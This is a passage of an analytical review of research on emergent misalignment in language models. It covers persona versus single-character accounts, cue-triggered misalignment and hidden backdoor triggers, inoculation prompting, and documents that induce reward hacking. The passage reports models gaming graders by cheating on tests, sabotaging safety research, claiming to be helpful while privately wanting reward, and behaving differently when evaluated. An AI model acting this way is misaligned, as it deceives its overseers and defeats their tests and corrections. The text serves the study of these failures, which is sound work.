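*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct case for a unified character. A latent variable is a factor that is not directly observed but explains a pattern in what is. Su and colleagues treat character as a lasting disposition inside the model that governs its answers across subjects, much like d in the formula p(act | s) = f(d, s). They use "persona" for the outward expression of that disposition, which may stay hidden in some situations.

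The researchers had GPT-5 answer ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance in the voice of an evil, a sycophantic or a hallucinating assistant. They then fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on these answers, and other copies on advice that was merely incorrect. The evil answers caused much more misalignment than the incorrect advice, which caused almost none. Scores on a broad knowledge test held steady after training on the evil answers but fell after training on the incorrect advice, so the misbehaviour was not a side effect of reduced capability. All three traits also carried over to subjects outside the training data, although the evil trait did so more weakly.

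These results show that a manner of answering can spread more readily than a set of errors. They are weaker evidence of emergent misalignment, because GPT-5 was instructed to display open malice in every answer. Going from malicious health advice to malicious car advice is a much smaller step than going from insecure code to a wish to enslave humanity. The near-zero result for incorrect advice is also hard to reconcile with Vetter and colleagues, who measured rates of 23% to 27% in the same Llama model after subtly harmful answers. Differences in the datasets and the judges' definitions may explain the gap. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence from inside the models is only correlational.

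The coin-toss test by Marks and colleagues gives a different reason to think that a model has one character. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message that broke off just before the result of a coin flip. In the message, the user promises to ask for a simple probability about dice if the coin lands one way, and for a program to work out how best to poison a city's water supply if it lands the other way. Claude's Assistant persona likes the first task and strongly dislikes the second. The model wrote the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time.

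The effect held across 50 versions, which paired five liked tasks with five disliked ones and switched heads and tails. The pretrained model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave each result a probability of about 50%. Later training therefore changed what the model wrote even when it was writing someone else's words. If the Assistant were only one character among many, its tastes should not affect how the model writes the result of a user's coin flip.

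Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, which would be the strongest form of unity. It may instead have learned to predict stories in which events tend to go the Assistant's way. A third possibility is "persona leakage", in which training a model to portray the Assistant makes the Assistant's traits more likely in everything the model writes, including other characters' lines. Similarly, an actor who has played one part for years may bring some of its mannerisms to other parts without sharing the character's aims.

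Leakage explains the coin flips without assuming the network has goals, but it also weakens the idea that personas are separate. If one character's traits affect all the others, training that corrupts the Assistant might make every persona somewhat worse. The experiment can't settle this because it involved no harmful training. In the published example, the disliked task is also dangerous, so a general reluctance to write text that leads towards a dangerous request would have the same effect as a preference. Pairing two harmless tasks, one of which the Assistant finds dull, would help distinguish between these explanations.

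### A new default would give the same answers

The main objection to the unified view is that the same broad change would be expected if models had a repertoire of characters. In the toy model with the Assistant and the villain, harmful answers were about equally common on every subject whether the Assistant had become worse or the villain often answered by default. A broad change is therefore little evidence for one account over the other.

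A common cause does not distinguish between the accounts either. The toxic persona feature responds to villains in pretraining documents, which the model saw long before the harmful fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues, who found the best evidence of a common cause, interpret it as a change in which character speaks. They say training amplifies one of the personas a model learned in pretraining, and OpenAI likewise concludes that models can represent a variety of personas.

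Misalignment can also spread across subjects without any training, and so without any lasting change to the model. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2026) put 16 narrow harmful examples in the prompt and found misaligned answers 1% to 24% of the time, depending on the model and the subject. Two examples were sometimes enough. The paper attributes the effect to a conflict between staying safe and following the pattern in the prompt. This explanation need not involve personas.

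The two accounts differ over what happens to the old Assistant. If the model has one character and training has corrupted it, the helpful Assistant no longer exists, but if training has changed the default persona, the Assistant is still there and should be easy to bring back. OpenAI restored good behaviour by strengthening a single feature, which favours the second account. In the same experiments, weakening the helpful features seldom made a normal model malicious, whereas strengthening the toxic features increased bad behaviour and weakening them reduced it. This also favours the second account, because if good and bad behaviour were opposite ends of one scale, weakening the helpful features should have made the model worse. The evidence is not decisive, since strengthening a feature for clear, practical advice might make almost any model answer blandly.

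Retraining gives a similar result without steering. Wang and colleagues took GPT-4o that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it again on good answers. After only 120 examples of secure code, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, and a similar amount of correct health advice left 0.5%, so the disposition was not very lasting. Later in the retraining, the model given health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one given secure code. The tendency to write insecure code partly survived after the malicious character had almost gone, which is easier to understand if the two were never parts of a single character.

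## Whether the change appears everywhere or only under certain cues

If harmful training damages a single disposition, the damage should show without any reminder of the training data. A model that has instead learned to adopt a bad persona in response to certain cues should behave well until one appears. The original insecure-code experiment fits neither prediction cleanly. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions 20% of the time, but Dubiński and colleagues point out that the rate rose to 65% when the researchers changed the prompts to evoke coding.

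Fine-tuning may change how a model behaves in general and also teach it tendencies that depend on features of the prompt, such as a code template. If only the prompt-dependent tendencies remain, the result is conditional misalignment, meaning the model misbehaves only when the prompt contains cues resembling the harmful training data.

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how the make-up of the training data could decide which tendency grows:

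score = a + b × c

probability of a harmful answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Here a is the model's general tendency to answer harmfully, c is 1 if the prompt contains the cue and 0 if it doesn't, and b is what the cue adds. The model starts with a = −5 and b = 0, and training continues until the score on the harmful examples reaches 2. If every example contains the cue, a and b contribute equally to the score, so training raises both by the same amount. If training also includes harmless examples without the cue, they keep a low, and b must supply the whole increase.

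| Training data | a | b | Harmful answers without the cue | Harmful answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Harmful examples only | −1.5 | 3.5 | 18% | 88% |
| Harmful examples with the cue, harmless ones without | −5 | 7 | 0.7% | 88% |

Someone who tested the last model without the cue would find nothing wrong with it.

### Diluting the harmful data

Dubiński and colleagues trained models on sets of recipes in which 10%, 20% or 30% were poisonous fish dishes and the rest were safe. They then asked each model ordinary questions and versions of the same questions that mentioned fish or the sea.

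The ordinary questions produced no misaligned answers at any of the three mixtures. With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to the user bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% of the time to a question about making money quickly in the maritime industry, and 1.4% of the time when asked to choose historical guests for a seafood dinner. The researchers sampled 100 answers per question, so the 1.4% rate could be due to chance, but the 8.7% rate is hard to explain that way. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness, on which broadly misaligned models do worse.

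The model's misbehaviour was broad, extending well beyond recipes, but only a narrow set of prompts brought it out. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, told Qureshi (2026) that it answered the maritime question by suggesting something like stealing cargo from ships. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* uses the term emergent misalignment only when both the prompt and the content of the answer fall outside the training domain. The cargo theft answer meets that standard, although its prompt, like the training data, concerns the sea.

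The second mixture combined insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, which differ from the code in subject and format. The researchers used a system prompt as the cue, instructing the model to put its answer inside a Python string.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, no cue | GPT-4o, code format | GPT-4.1, no cue | GPT-4.1, code format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
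| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

When a tenth of its training data was harmless conversation, GPT-4o looked almost normal, but a quarter of its answers in the code format were misaligned. Models trained on data with only 5% insecure code still showed some misalignment in that format. This fits Wang and colleagues' observation that the toxic persona feature rose when 5% of the examples were bad, before any misbehaviour appeared.

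The results differed greatly between questions, which the averages don't show. When a user offered to grant the model one wish, misaligned answers in the code format could become rarer as the share of insecure code rose. The researchers trained six models at each of three mixtures, and the confidence intervals for the peak and the trough did not overlap, so the drop was not noise. If a character simply absorbed its exposures, more exposure should make it worse on average, as happened here, but should not make it better on some questions and worse on others.

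Harmless conversations in the training data probably have much the same effect as the penalty that Soligo et al. used to produce narrow misalignment. A model can normally fit harmful data more easily by becoming bad in general, but this works poorly once the same training run also rewards good answers to ordinary questions. The model can fit both kinds of example by learning to tell them apart.

### Correcting the model afterwards

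A developer who discovers the problem late could then train the model on good examples. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models trained on insecure code and fine-tuned them on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. After all 10,000, misaligned answers were close to zero on ordinary questions and 0.41% in the code format, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. With 100 answers to each of eight questions for each of three training runs, 0.41% is at most about ten answers, mostly to two of the questions.

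This residue is real but small, much smaller than what remains after mixing. The original insecure-code dataset has 6,000 examples, so adding 10,000 good ones afterwards makes insecure code 37.5% of the total. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed good data with insecure code, only 20% insecure code left a rate of 22.3% under the same cue. Good data seem to remove far more of the cue-bound tendency when they come last. The toy calculation doesn't predict this, because examples without the cue should not change b. Perhaps long training on other material gradually overwrites what the model had learned about code.

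Other evidence on how easily misalignment can be reversed is weaker than it looks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover after a handful of good examples, but much of the recovery came from a difference in answer length between the two datasets. When the researchers matched the lengths without changing the meaning, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The rapid recoveries that Wang and colleagues reported after about 120 examples may or may not depend on a similar artefact.

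### Explaining the harmful answers

A developer can also keep the harmful answers and change the requests. Betley and colleagues did this as a control in their original work. The answers contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it openly and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a course on security. Models trained on these pairs did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues inferred that training on insecure code causes broader misbehaviour when the code implies bad intentions, and that a model can learn the same code harmlessly when the request explains it.

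Dubiński and colleagues revised this conclusion by testing the control models with questions framed as requests from a teacher. The user said that the answer was for class materials, would contain no intentional errors, and was for legitimate purposes only. GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time on average with this framing, and almost never without it. One answer said that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the framing, so the framing alone does not cause the misbehaviour.

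The revision applies much less to GPT-4o. Its educational models gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time under the teacher's framing and 0.4% in a code template. Explaining the request may protect some models almost completely, though nobody has shown why GPT-4.1 is more vulnerable.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of reframing into a general method in *Inoculation Prompting*. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that asks for or excuses the unwanted behaviour, then remove the instruction when they use the model.

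The simplest experiment used maths questions with correct answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 normally learned both habits and carried them into unrelated conversations. When the same answers were used and each training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. An instruction to use capitals had the opposite effect, and the model kept the Spanish. In a second experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Adding the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish half produced a model that reliably answered in French.

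### Why the instruction changes what a model learns

Tan and colleagues' explanation is that training changes a model most when an answer surprises it. The training penalty shows why. If p is the model's probability for an answer and the formula above gives p from a score, then raising the score by a tiny amount reduces the penalty, −log p, at the rate

1 − p

Suppose a model answers in Spanish 1% of the time without an instruction to do so and 99% of the time with one. Training pushes the score for Spanish up with a strength of 0.99 without the instruction and 0.01 with it, which is 99 times weaker. Because the instruction already makes Spanish answers likely, training with it does little to make the model answer in Spanish more often in general.

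Suppose that in the toy calculation the model's score starts at −5 and an instruction to be harmful adds 6. The score on the training examples then starts at 1 and needs to rise by only 1 to reach the target. If training splits this rise equally, a goes from −5 to −4.5 and b from 0 to 0.5. After training, the model answers harmfully 1.1% of the time without the instruction and 88% of the time with it, up from 73% with the instruction before training. Inoculation should therefore protect the model's default behavior without making the instruction any safer.

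The Bayesian example reaches the same result by treating answers as evidence about the Assistant. Insecure code hardly raised the weight of the malicious Assistant when a user had requested it. The surprise account doesn't require personas, and it works equally well for speaking Spanish, which is not a bad character trait.

Several of Tan and colleagues' checks support the idea that the instruction has to account for the behaviour. They compared four instructions for insecure code. An instruction describing the model as malicious and evil reduced emergent misalignment, as did one saying that its code often had subtle errors. A placebo with nearly the same wording as the second, but no mention of errors, had no such effect, and neither did a meaningless string of characters. They also taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, after which the words "You are Bob" worked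 as an inoculation against Spanish. The same method worked less well for a character called Alice, who wrote in capitals.

A single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset, even when the instruction was absent. It is odd that the instruction worked for unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos, because they are not malicious. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model associates such answers with bad intent. Instructions that mentioned malice worked better than ones that mentioned only evil.

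### What inoculated models still do

Tan and colleagues had found that some system prompts brought the misbehaviour back, including one that merely described the model as a writer of insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless prompts could too. They inoculated GPT-4.1 models against insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, then told them, for example, to be a direct, honest assistant or a maximally truth-seeking AI. The models became misaligned under these prompts, but the original GPT-4.1 and models trained on secure code did not. A prompt that encouraged political incorrectness had an especially large effect.

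An honest assistant is close to the opposite of a malicious one, but both instructions are short statements about what kind of assistant the model is. The model may have learned to associate such a statement at the start of a conversation with bad behaviour, and paid less attention to its content. Dubiński and colleagues also cite a small study by Joseph Bejjani in which the instructions that best protected a model during ordinary use were the strongest triggers when he used them again.

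These experiments trained models on answers the models would not have produced themselves. Developers who use reinforcement learning mostly train a model on its own answers, which is called on-policy training. The model should assign those answers a higher probability, so if training on improbable answers drives the change, on-policy training should do less damage.

To test this, Dubiński and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to answer trivia questions with obvious lies and handle everything else truthfully. They then trained GPT-4.1 on either its own lies or Qwen's, with the instruction in place. They discarded every answer containing a word that began with the letter a, because a model has almost nothing to learn from its own unfiltered output.

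When the prompt included the exact training instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the usual open-ended questions 21.6% of the time after training on Qwen's lies and 11.6% after training on its own. Prompts that resembled the instruction or reversed its meaning had no effect on the model trained on its own lies. On-policy training also considerably reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B. Across a range of datasets, conditional misalignment was higher when the model assigned lower probability to the training answers, as the surprise account predicts. But even 11.6% is strange, since the instruction had told the model to be truthful about everything except trivia.

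Written reasoning may also help. If a model first writes that the user wants a wrong answer as part of a game, that reasoning provides an innocent explanation for the answer. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on lies that Qwen had produced after reasoning, and compared the results with those of training on lies produced without reasoning.

| What DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on | Misaligned answers with the training instruction |
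|---|---|
| Lies written without reasoning | 18.4% |
| Lies written after reasoning, with the reasoning removed | 6.3% |
| Lies written after reasoning, with the reasoning included | 3.1% |

Most of the drop from 18.4% to 3.1% appears in the middle row, where the model never saw an explanation. This may be because Qwen writes different lies after it has reasoned, or because of the empty reasoning tags left in the data. Including the reasoning halved a rate that was already low, so the evidence that explanations protect the model is weaker than the full drop suggests.

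### Ninety harmless facts and a formatting cue

A cue can also bring out a whole identity. Dubiński and colleagues describe an experiment from *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025), in which Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions about personal matters, such as a favourite composer. The answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography but never named him. A single answer, such as Wagner, fits many people, but all 90 together fit only Hitler. The researchers mixed these examples with 3,000 ordinary ones, and only the 90 included an instruction to put the answer between a start marker and an end marker.

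The trained model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well. When a prompt included the formatting instruction, it answered as Hitler and became broadly misaligned. Evans told Qureshi that the model expressed Hitler's political views even though the researchers had carefully kept politics out of the training data. The researchers got similar effects with American presidents, including early ones who have been written about far less.

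Absorbing harmful content doesn't easily explain these results, because none of the 90 answers was harmful. The model must have combined the answers with what it had learned about Hitler in pretraining. A filter that examines one training example at a time could therefore miss the problem.

Dubiński and colleagues tried to prevent this by inoculation, adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training data. The models did nothing unusual in tests without the formatting cue, so these figures are from tests that included it. In tests without the instruction, models that had not been inoculated gave Hitler's name 31% of the time when asked for their own. Inoculated models almost never did, apart from one of the ten, which the researchers excluded. With the instruction restored, the inoculated models gave Hitler's name nearly 100% of the time.

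A model that adopts an unexpected character when told to is partly just obeying, but models also gave Hitler's name after being told to be funny when role-playing, and even after being told never to adopt unexpected characters. With the instruction to be funny, models from some training runs never gave the name, while others gave it up to 90% of the time. A different inoculation prompt, which mentioned a well-known person from the 20th century, suppressed the name in every run, and only closely similar prompts brought it back.

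Models that took on the name did not always behave accordingly. The instruction raised inoculated models' rate of misaligned answers to the usual questions from 6% to 13%, a much smaller change than in how they identified themselves.

### Misalignment from reward hacking

The experiments described so far used small datasets designed to produce bad behavior. A more realistic source of harmful training is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking in 2025 with the reinforcement learning environments the company uses for its own models.

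Learning to cheat on coding tasks led a model to misbehave more broadly. According to Evans, the model tried to sabotage safety research when the researchers used it to help with a real codebase. When asked about its goals, it sometimes reasoned privately that it wanted only reward, then told the user it wanted to be helpful and harmless.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model standard safety training on conversations. Dubiński and colleagues report that the misalignment disappeared from tests that resembled conversations, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model carried out tasks with tools as an agent. MacDiarmid and colleagues call this context-dependent misalignment, and it arose without anyone planting a trigger. The safety training covered conversations but left behavior in agent tasks largely unchanged, much as harmless chat data did for models trained on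 insecure code.

Inoculation, which here meant telling the model during training that cheating was allowed, reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun to use the method in training Claude. Dubiński and colleagues suggest several reasons why it worked better than in their own experiments. The model trained on its own answers and wrote out its reasoning, and cheating on a test is a milder offence than the ones they studied, so it may have weaker links to malice in the pretraining data. The tests also left out the training instruction, which is the most likely trigger for misalignment. When MacDiarmid and colleagues instead added the permission to finished transcripts and fine-tuned on those, misalignment persisted, especially in agentic tests. Inoculation therefore seems to work well only if the model is given the instruction while it produces its answers.

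### Closeness to the training data

A cue's effect can be a matter of degree. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, examined whether a question's similarity to the training data predicts how badly a model will answer it. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* reaches the compatible conclusion that misalignment appears more readily when training and test prompts share an underlying structure.

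Li and colleagues made their measurement before any harmful training. They ran the original model on the training prompts, recorded its internal activity and averaged it to find the centre of the dataset. They did the same for each of 822 questions that people had put to chatbots, and calculated

distance = 1 − cosine similarity between the question and the centre

They then fine-tuned the model and had another model score its answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the questions nearest to the training data received the most harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. For the original models, it was −0.07.

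The figure makes the link look tighter than it would be for single questions, because Li and colleagues sorted the questions by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20. They also report each model at the layer where the correlation was strongest, although it held across many layers. Open-ended questions leave more room for a harmful reply, and they lay closer to the three datasets of bad advice, which could help explain the correlation for those datasets. It cannot explain the result for the fourth dataset, insecure code, where the researchers did not find that open-ended questions lay closer.

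Format contributes to closeness. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code with the same content, and insecure code as advice, and this cut the misalignment rate by about half on average. A direction that marked misalignment in a model trained on insecure code did not carry over to a model trained on medical advice. Removing it from the medical model raised the misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the medical model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%.

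They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona, because when they told the original models to be evil, they found no consistent relationship between distance and harmfulness. Correlations ranged from −0.66 in one model to 0.69 in another. Costa and Vicente cite this as a challenge to the persona account.

The challenge is strong against the view that a persona takes over everywhere to the same degree, but weaker against the mixture formula, in which a persona's weight depends on the prompt. An instruction to be evil accompanies every question, so it can raise the villain's weight on all of them, and there is no reason for the effect to depend on how closely a question resembles insecure code. Fine-tuning could raise the villain's weight most on prompts that resemble the training data. The comparison shows that the two methods affect different prompts, but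 the character that answers could still be similar.

Closeness also has limits as a predictor. When Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of a question, which barely changed its meaning, average harmfulness varied by 52 to 74 points between versions. Distance did not predict these changes, but a direction they had fitted to the models' earlier answers did so moderately well, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. The models' behaviour evidently depends on features of the prompt that a person would not recognise as cues.

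### Which case ordinary pretraining resembles

The experiments suggest that purely harmful data change a model's default behavior, while harmful data mixed with good data or given an innocent explanation tend to cause a change that appears only under certain cues. Both patterns have exceptions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. It also reports that models mastered the harmful task before they became misaligned in general, so stopping training early avoided most of the damage. Even purely harmful data may therefore change the default only in large models trained for a long time. An innocent explanation doesn't always tie the change to cues either, since the educational GPT-4o models showed hardly any cue-bound change.

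Pretraining looks much more like the mixed case. Harmful passages are a small part of the training text, and they usually come with cues about what kind of text they are. The knife story opens like a story, and an abusive forum post has a forum's layout and tone. A model can predict both cruel and kind text by learning which cues go with each. Korbak and colleagues made such cues explicit by adding tags to toxic sentences, and their model's default output was largely free of the toxic style.

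The order of training also suggests that harmful pretraining text should have little effect in ordinary use and more when a prompt resembles its source. Developers teach a model to be a helpful assistant after pretraining, much as the 10,000 good conversations followed the insecure code. The comparison is imperfect because a model fresh from pretraining has no default character for harmful text to shift, while the fine-tuning experiments started with an Assistant that was already well behaved.

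OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* comes closer to a direct test. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and the later training that produces an assistant. Training a model on misaligned documents at this stage made it less aligned in situations close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model had learned to reason. In realistic tests of chat and agentic work, the model scored about the same whether it had been trained on aligned or misaligned documents. OpenAI calls these early negative results for one model, and other kinds of document might have a more durable effect.

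Training meant to instil good behaviour can have equally narrow effects. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, remarked that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Evans, by contrast, told Qureshi that he would expect training on ethical behaviour in a limited domain to spread to others. Both can be right if the spread depends on what else is in the training data. Developers combine material from many teams and suppliers, each with its own format, and Dubiński and colleagues cite work by Murray and others showing that models learn unintended links between these formats and behaviour.

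### A second persona or one character under a cue

Dubiński and colleagues interpret their models as having completely different personas, with trivial details of the prompt deciding which one appears. The best evidence for this is that so much changes at once. A code format brings out harmful advice, extreme opinions and deception about subjects unrelated to code. In the experiment with the 90 facts, the formatting cue also changes the name the model gives for itself, whereas a single character reacting to its situation would be expected to keep the same name.

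The evidence from the fish recipes is less clear. More than nine in ten answers to the fishing question were still acceptable, and the model never claimed a new identity. These results fit an Assistant that has learned to sometimes answer badly when a prompt involves the sea about as well as they fit a second persona that occasionally answers.

People also have patterns of behaviour that depend on cues. Some children at Mischel and Shoda's camp became aggressive only when an adult warned them, and others only when a peer was friendly. These "if... then..." profiles were stable, and we wouldn't normally say that each child had two personalities. The term b × c in the toy calculation is the same kind of profile. A warning means something to a child, whereas a Python string gives a model no reason to be cruel. But in the experiments on cultural frame switching, pictures changed how people explained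 a fish's behaviour without giving them a reason to explain it differently. Those people were switching between ways of thinking they had practised for years, though, while the model needed 90 examples to connect a new cue to a character it had already learned.

Models may also have some knowledge of how cues affect their behaviour. Tan and colleagues cite a finding that models with a hidden trigger agree with the statement that their behaviour depends on an unusual feature of the user's message. This knowledge could belong to a single character aware of its own quirk, or to the network that portrays several characters.

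Longer conversations could help here too, just as they could distinguish a villain from a corrupted Assistant in the first toy model. Researchers could let a model give one harmful answer under the cue, delete the cue but keep the answer, and then ask about something else. The misbehaviour should continue if the cue had selected a persona, and mostly stop if one character had been reacting to the cue. Researchers would also need to give the edited conversation to the original model, because a harmful answer in the prompt can lead even that model to give another.

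## Whether reading harmful text works like being trained to say it

In most experiments on emergent misalignment, researchers train the Assistant to give harmful answers. This is closer to rehearsing an act than to watching one in a film. Bandura's distinction between acquiring a behaviour and performing it suggests that this difference could matter a great deal.

However, training on a text makes its words more probable, so the model practises producing every example rather than just reading it. In a pretraining document, the words belong to a narrator, a character or a web page's author. In fine-tuning on conversations, they usually belong to the Assistant, because many researchers, including Vetter and colleagues, train the model on the replies but not on the user's messages.

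The persona selection model suggests the hypothesis that a text changes the default character when it contains information about the Assistant, and otherwise mostly adds knowledge.

### Web pages about villains

Vetter and colleagues looked for the kind of text that persona features come from. They took 23 features that made models misbehave when strengthened and measured how active each was on a million web pages, divided evenly among 24 topics. The developers of the four models have not published their training data, so the pages came from an open pretraining corpus. The results therefore indicate what sort of page activates a feature, but not which pages the model learned it from.

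Some features were most active on fan-site profiles of fictional villains. Others were most active on first-person accounts of abuse and domination, or on reports by vigilantes who presented harm as self-defence. The sarcasm features were active on mocking pages about many different subjects. Many of the top pages were blogs and opinion posts, so a filter that removed only plainly harmful text would miss some of them.

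The researchers then tested whether such pages could cause emergent misalignment. They selected 1,000 pages for each of three features. One language model wrote a user request to go with each page, and another removed leftover web formatting. The cleaned page became the Assistant's answer. In a second version, a language model used each page only as a starting point for a new request and answer.

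The highest misalignment rate from the cleaned human-written pages was 4.58%, in Gemma 3 27B, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. Synthetic pairs based on the same pages gave 10.42%, with just under 10% incoherent. Gemma 2 9B reached 10.83% on pairs made from the pages chosen for the larger model. Synthetic pairs based on random pages gave only 3.96% in Gemma 3, so the subject matter accounts for more than half of the effect there. The highest of these rates is well below the 25% to 35% the same model reached after training on subtly harmful advice.

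The incoherence makes the human-written pages look safer than they may be. Incoherent answers never count as misaligned, so a model that often rambles cannot have a high misalignment rate. Among coherent answers alone, the rates for Gemma 3 are about 6.7% after the cleaned pages and 11.5% after the synthetic pairs, a smaller gap than among all answers. For Gemma 2 at the highest learning rate, the order reverses, with 8.6% after the cleaned pages and 7.5% after the synthetic pairs. The 8.6% is uncertain because nearly three-quarters of Gemma 2's answers after the cleaned pages were incoherent, but it gives little support to the idea that human-written text is harmless.

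A more basic limitation is that every version put the text in the Assistant's turn, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate reading from saying. It compares two kinds of text the Assistant learned to say, one that looked like an answer and one that looked like a web page. Training on web pages in place of replies may mainly teach the model that the Assistant recites web pages, which would explain the incoherence. Vetter and colleagues leave open whether the synthetic pairs worked better because of their format or because a language model had written them. They suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the Assistant's role without creating a new one. Researchers could test this by comparing the effects of training on the same text as plain documents and as the Assistant's replies.

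### Toxic text in pretraining

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did train models on harmful text as plain documents. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on roughly 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. The 4chan posts made up 0% to 25% of the total. They trained two models at each level and tried several ways of making them less toxic.

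The table shows the average toxicity, from 0 to 100, of text the models wrote in response to prompts about minorities and other groups. Preference training teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The steering directed models away from toxicity.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
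| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on 4chan posts made the untreated model more toxic, but every treatment left it less toxic than the model trained only on clean text. The advantage was very small with ordinary fine-tuning and largest with steering, where it peaked when 4chan posts made up about 10% of the training data and shrank above that.

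Li and colleagues attribute this to how a model stores concepts. A rare concept tends to overlap heavily with unrelated ones, so suppressing it disturbs them too. More examples give the concept a more distinct direction. In a tiny artificial model, adding data about a rare feature reduced this overlap. The direct evidence from Olmo-1B is modest. Simple classifiers that detected toxicity from the model's internal activity were about one percentage point more accurate after training with 25% 4chan posts than with none.

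This supports the view that harmful documents add knowledge. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports the reverse experiment, in which removing toxic text from pretraining made models less likely to produce toxic text but worse at recognising it. Maini and colleagues' model trained only on the safest text complied with more harmful requests than one trained on everything, which fits the same pattern.

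The higher toxicity of the untreated model is not a strong objection, because a model fresh from pretraining has no Assistant, and one whose training text is 10% 4chan posts should sometimes write like a 4chan user. But the knowledge alone did not protect the model. Adversarial prompts drew harmful text from untreated models 82% of the time when their training text included 4chan posts and 80% when it did not. Strong steering lowered these rates to 38.5% and 46%. The study also measured abusive language, so it could miss an Assistant that remains polite while giving worse advice.

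### Documents about reward hacking

The hypothesis makes a bolder prediction about text that describes the Assistant. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) tested the effect of training on documents that say a model cheats but don't show it cheating. One set, of about 150 million tokens, said that Claude often exploits flaws in how its work is graded. The other, of about 92 million tokens, said that Claude never does. Both sets discussed reward hacking and used related terms about equally often, so any difference in their effects should come from what they claimed, not from the topic.

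The researchers trained several pretrained models on each set, then tested them on tasks with an incentive to cheat, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with known faults. The largest model, labelled XL, cheated 4.7% of the time before this training. The rate rose to 9.1% after training on documents saying that Claude cheats, and fell to 3.5% after training on documents saying that it doesn't. In a Claude Haiku model, the corresponding rates were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%. However, the documents about cheating did not raise the rate in model L, and the documents about honesty did not lower it in model S, which often failed to stay on task anyway.

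Realistic later training removed the worst effects. Attempts to tamper with the tests that graded the model's code fell to zero or close to it, and nearly all of the extra deception disappeared. Smaller increases in cheating and flattery sometimes remained. In a further experiment, the researchers trained the models to be helpful, which left them with very little interest in reward, and then rewarded them for cheating. All of the models began to cheat more, but those that had earlier read documents saying that Claude cheats reasoned about reward much more often than the others. The documents had evidently had a lasting effect that ordinary tests did not reveal, much as Bandura's children could reproduce the attacks once someone offered them stickers.

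These results are good evidence that claims about Claude can affect its behaviour. They are weaker evidence that the claims have to be about Claude to have this effect, because the researchers did not test documents saying that human programmers, or an unrelated AI system, often cheat.

Marks and colleagues describe a similar experiment in which a model called Llama Nemotron was trained on documents stating that it adds type hints (labels for the kinds of data in a program) only when someone is evaluating it. After training, the model did add type hints when it was told or could infer that it was being evaluated. Type hints are harmless, so a general shift towards bad behaviour cannot explain the result.

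### Pretraining on good and bad AIs

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, applied the idea to pretraining from the start. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. One received ordinary web text, and another received the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more received ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving well for one model and badly for the other. The documents included news articles, research papers and film summaries.

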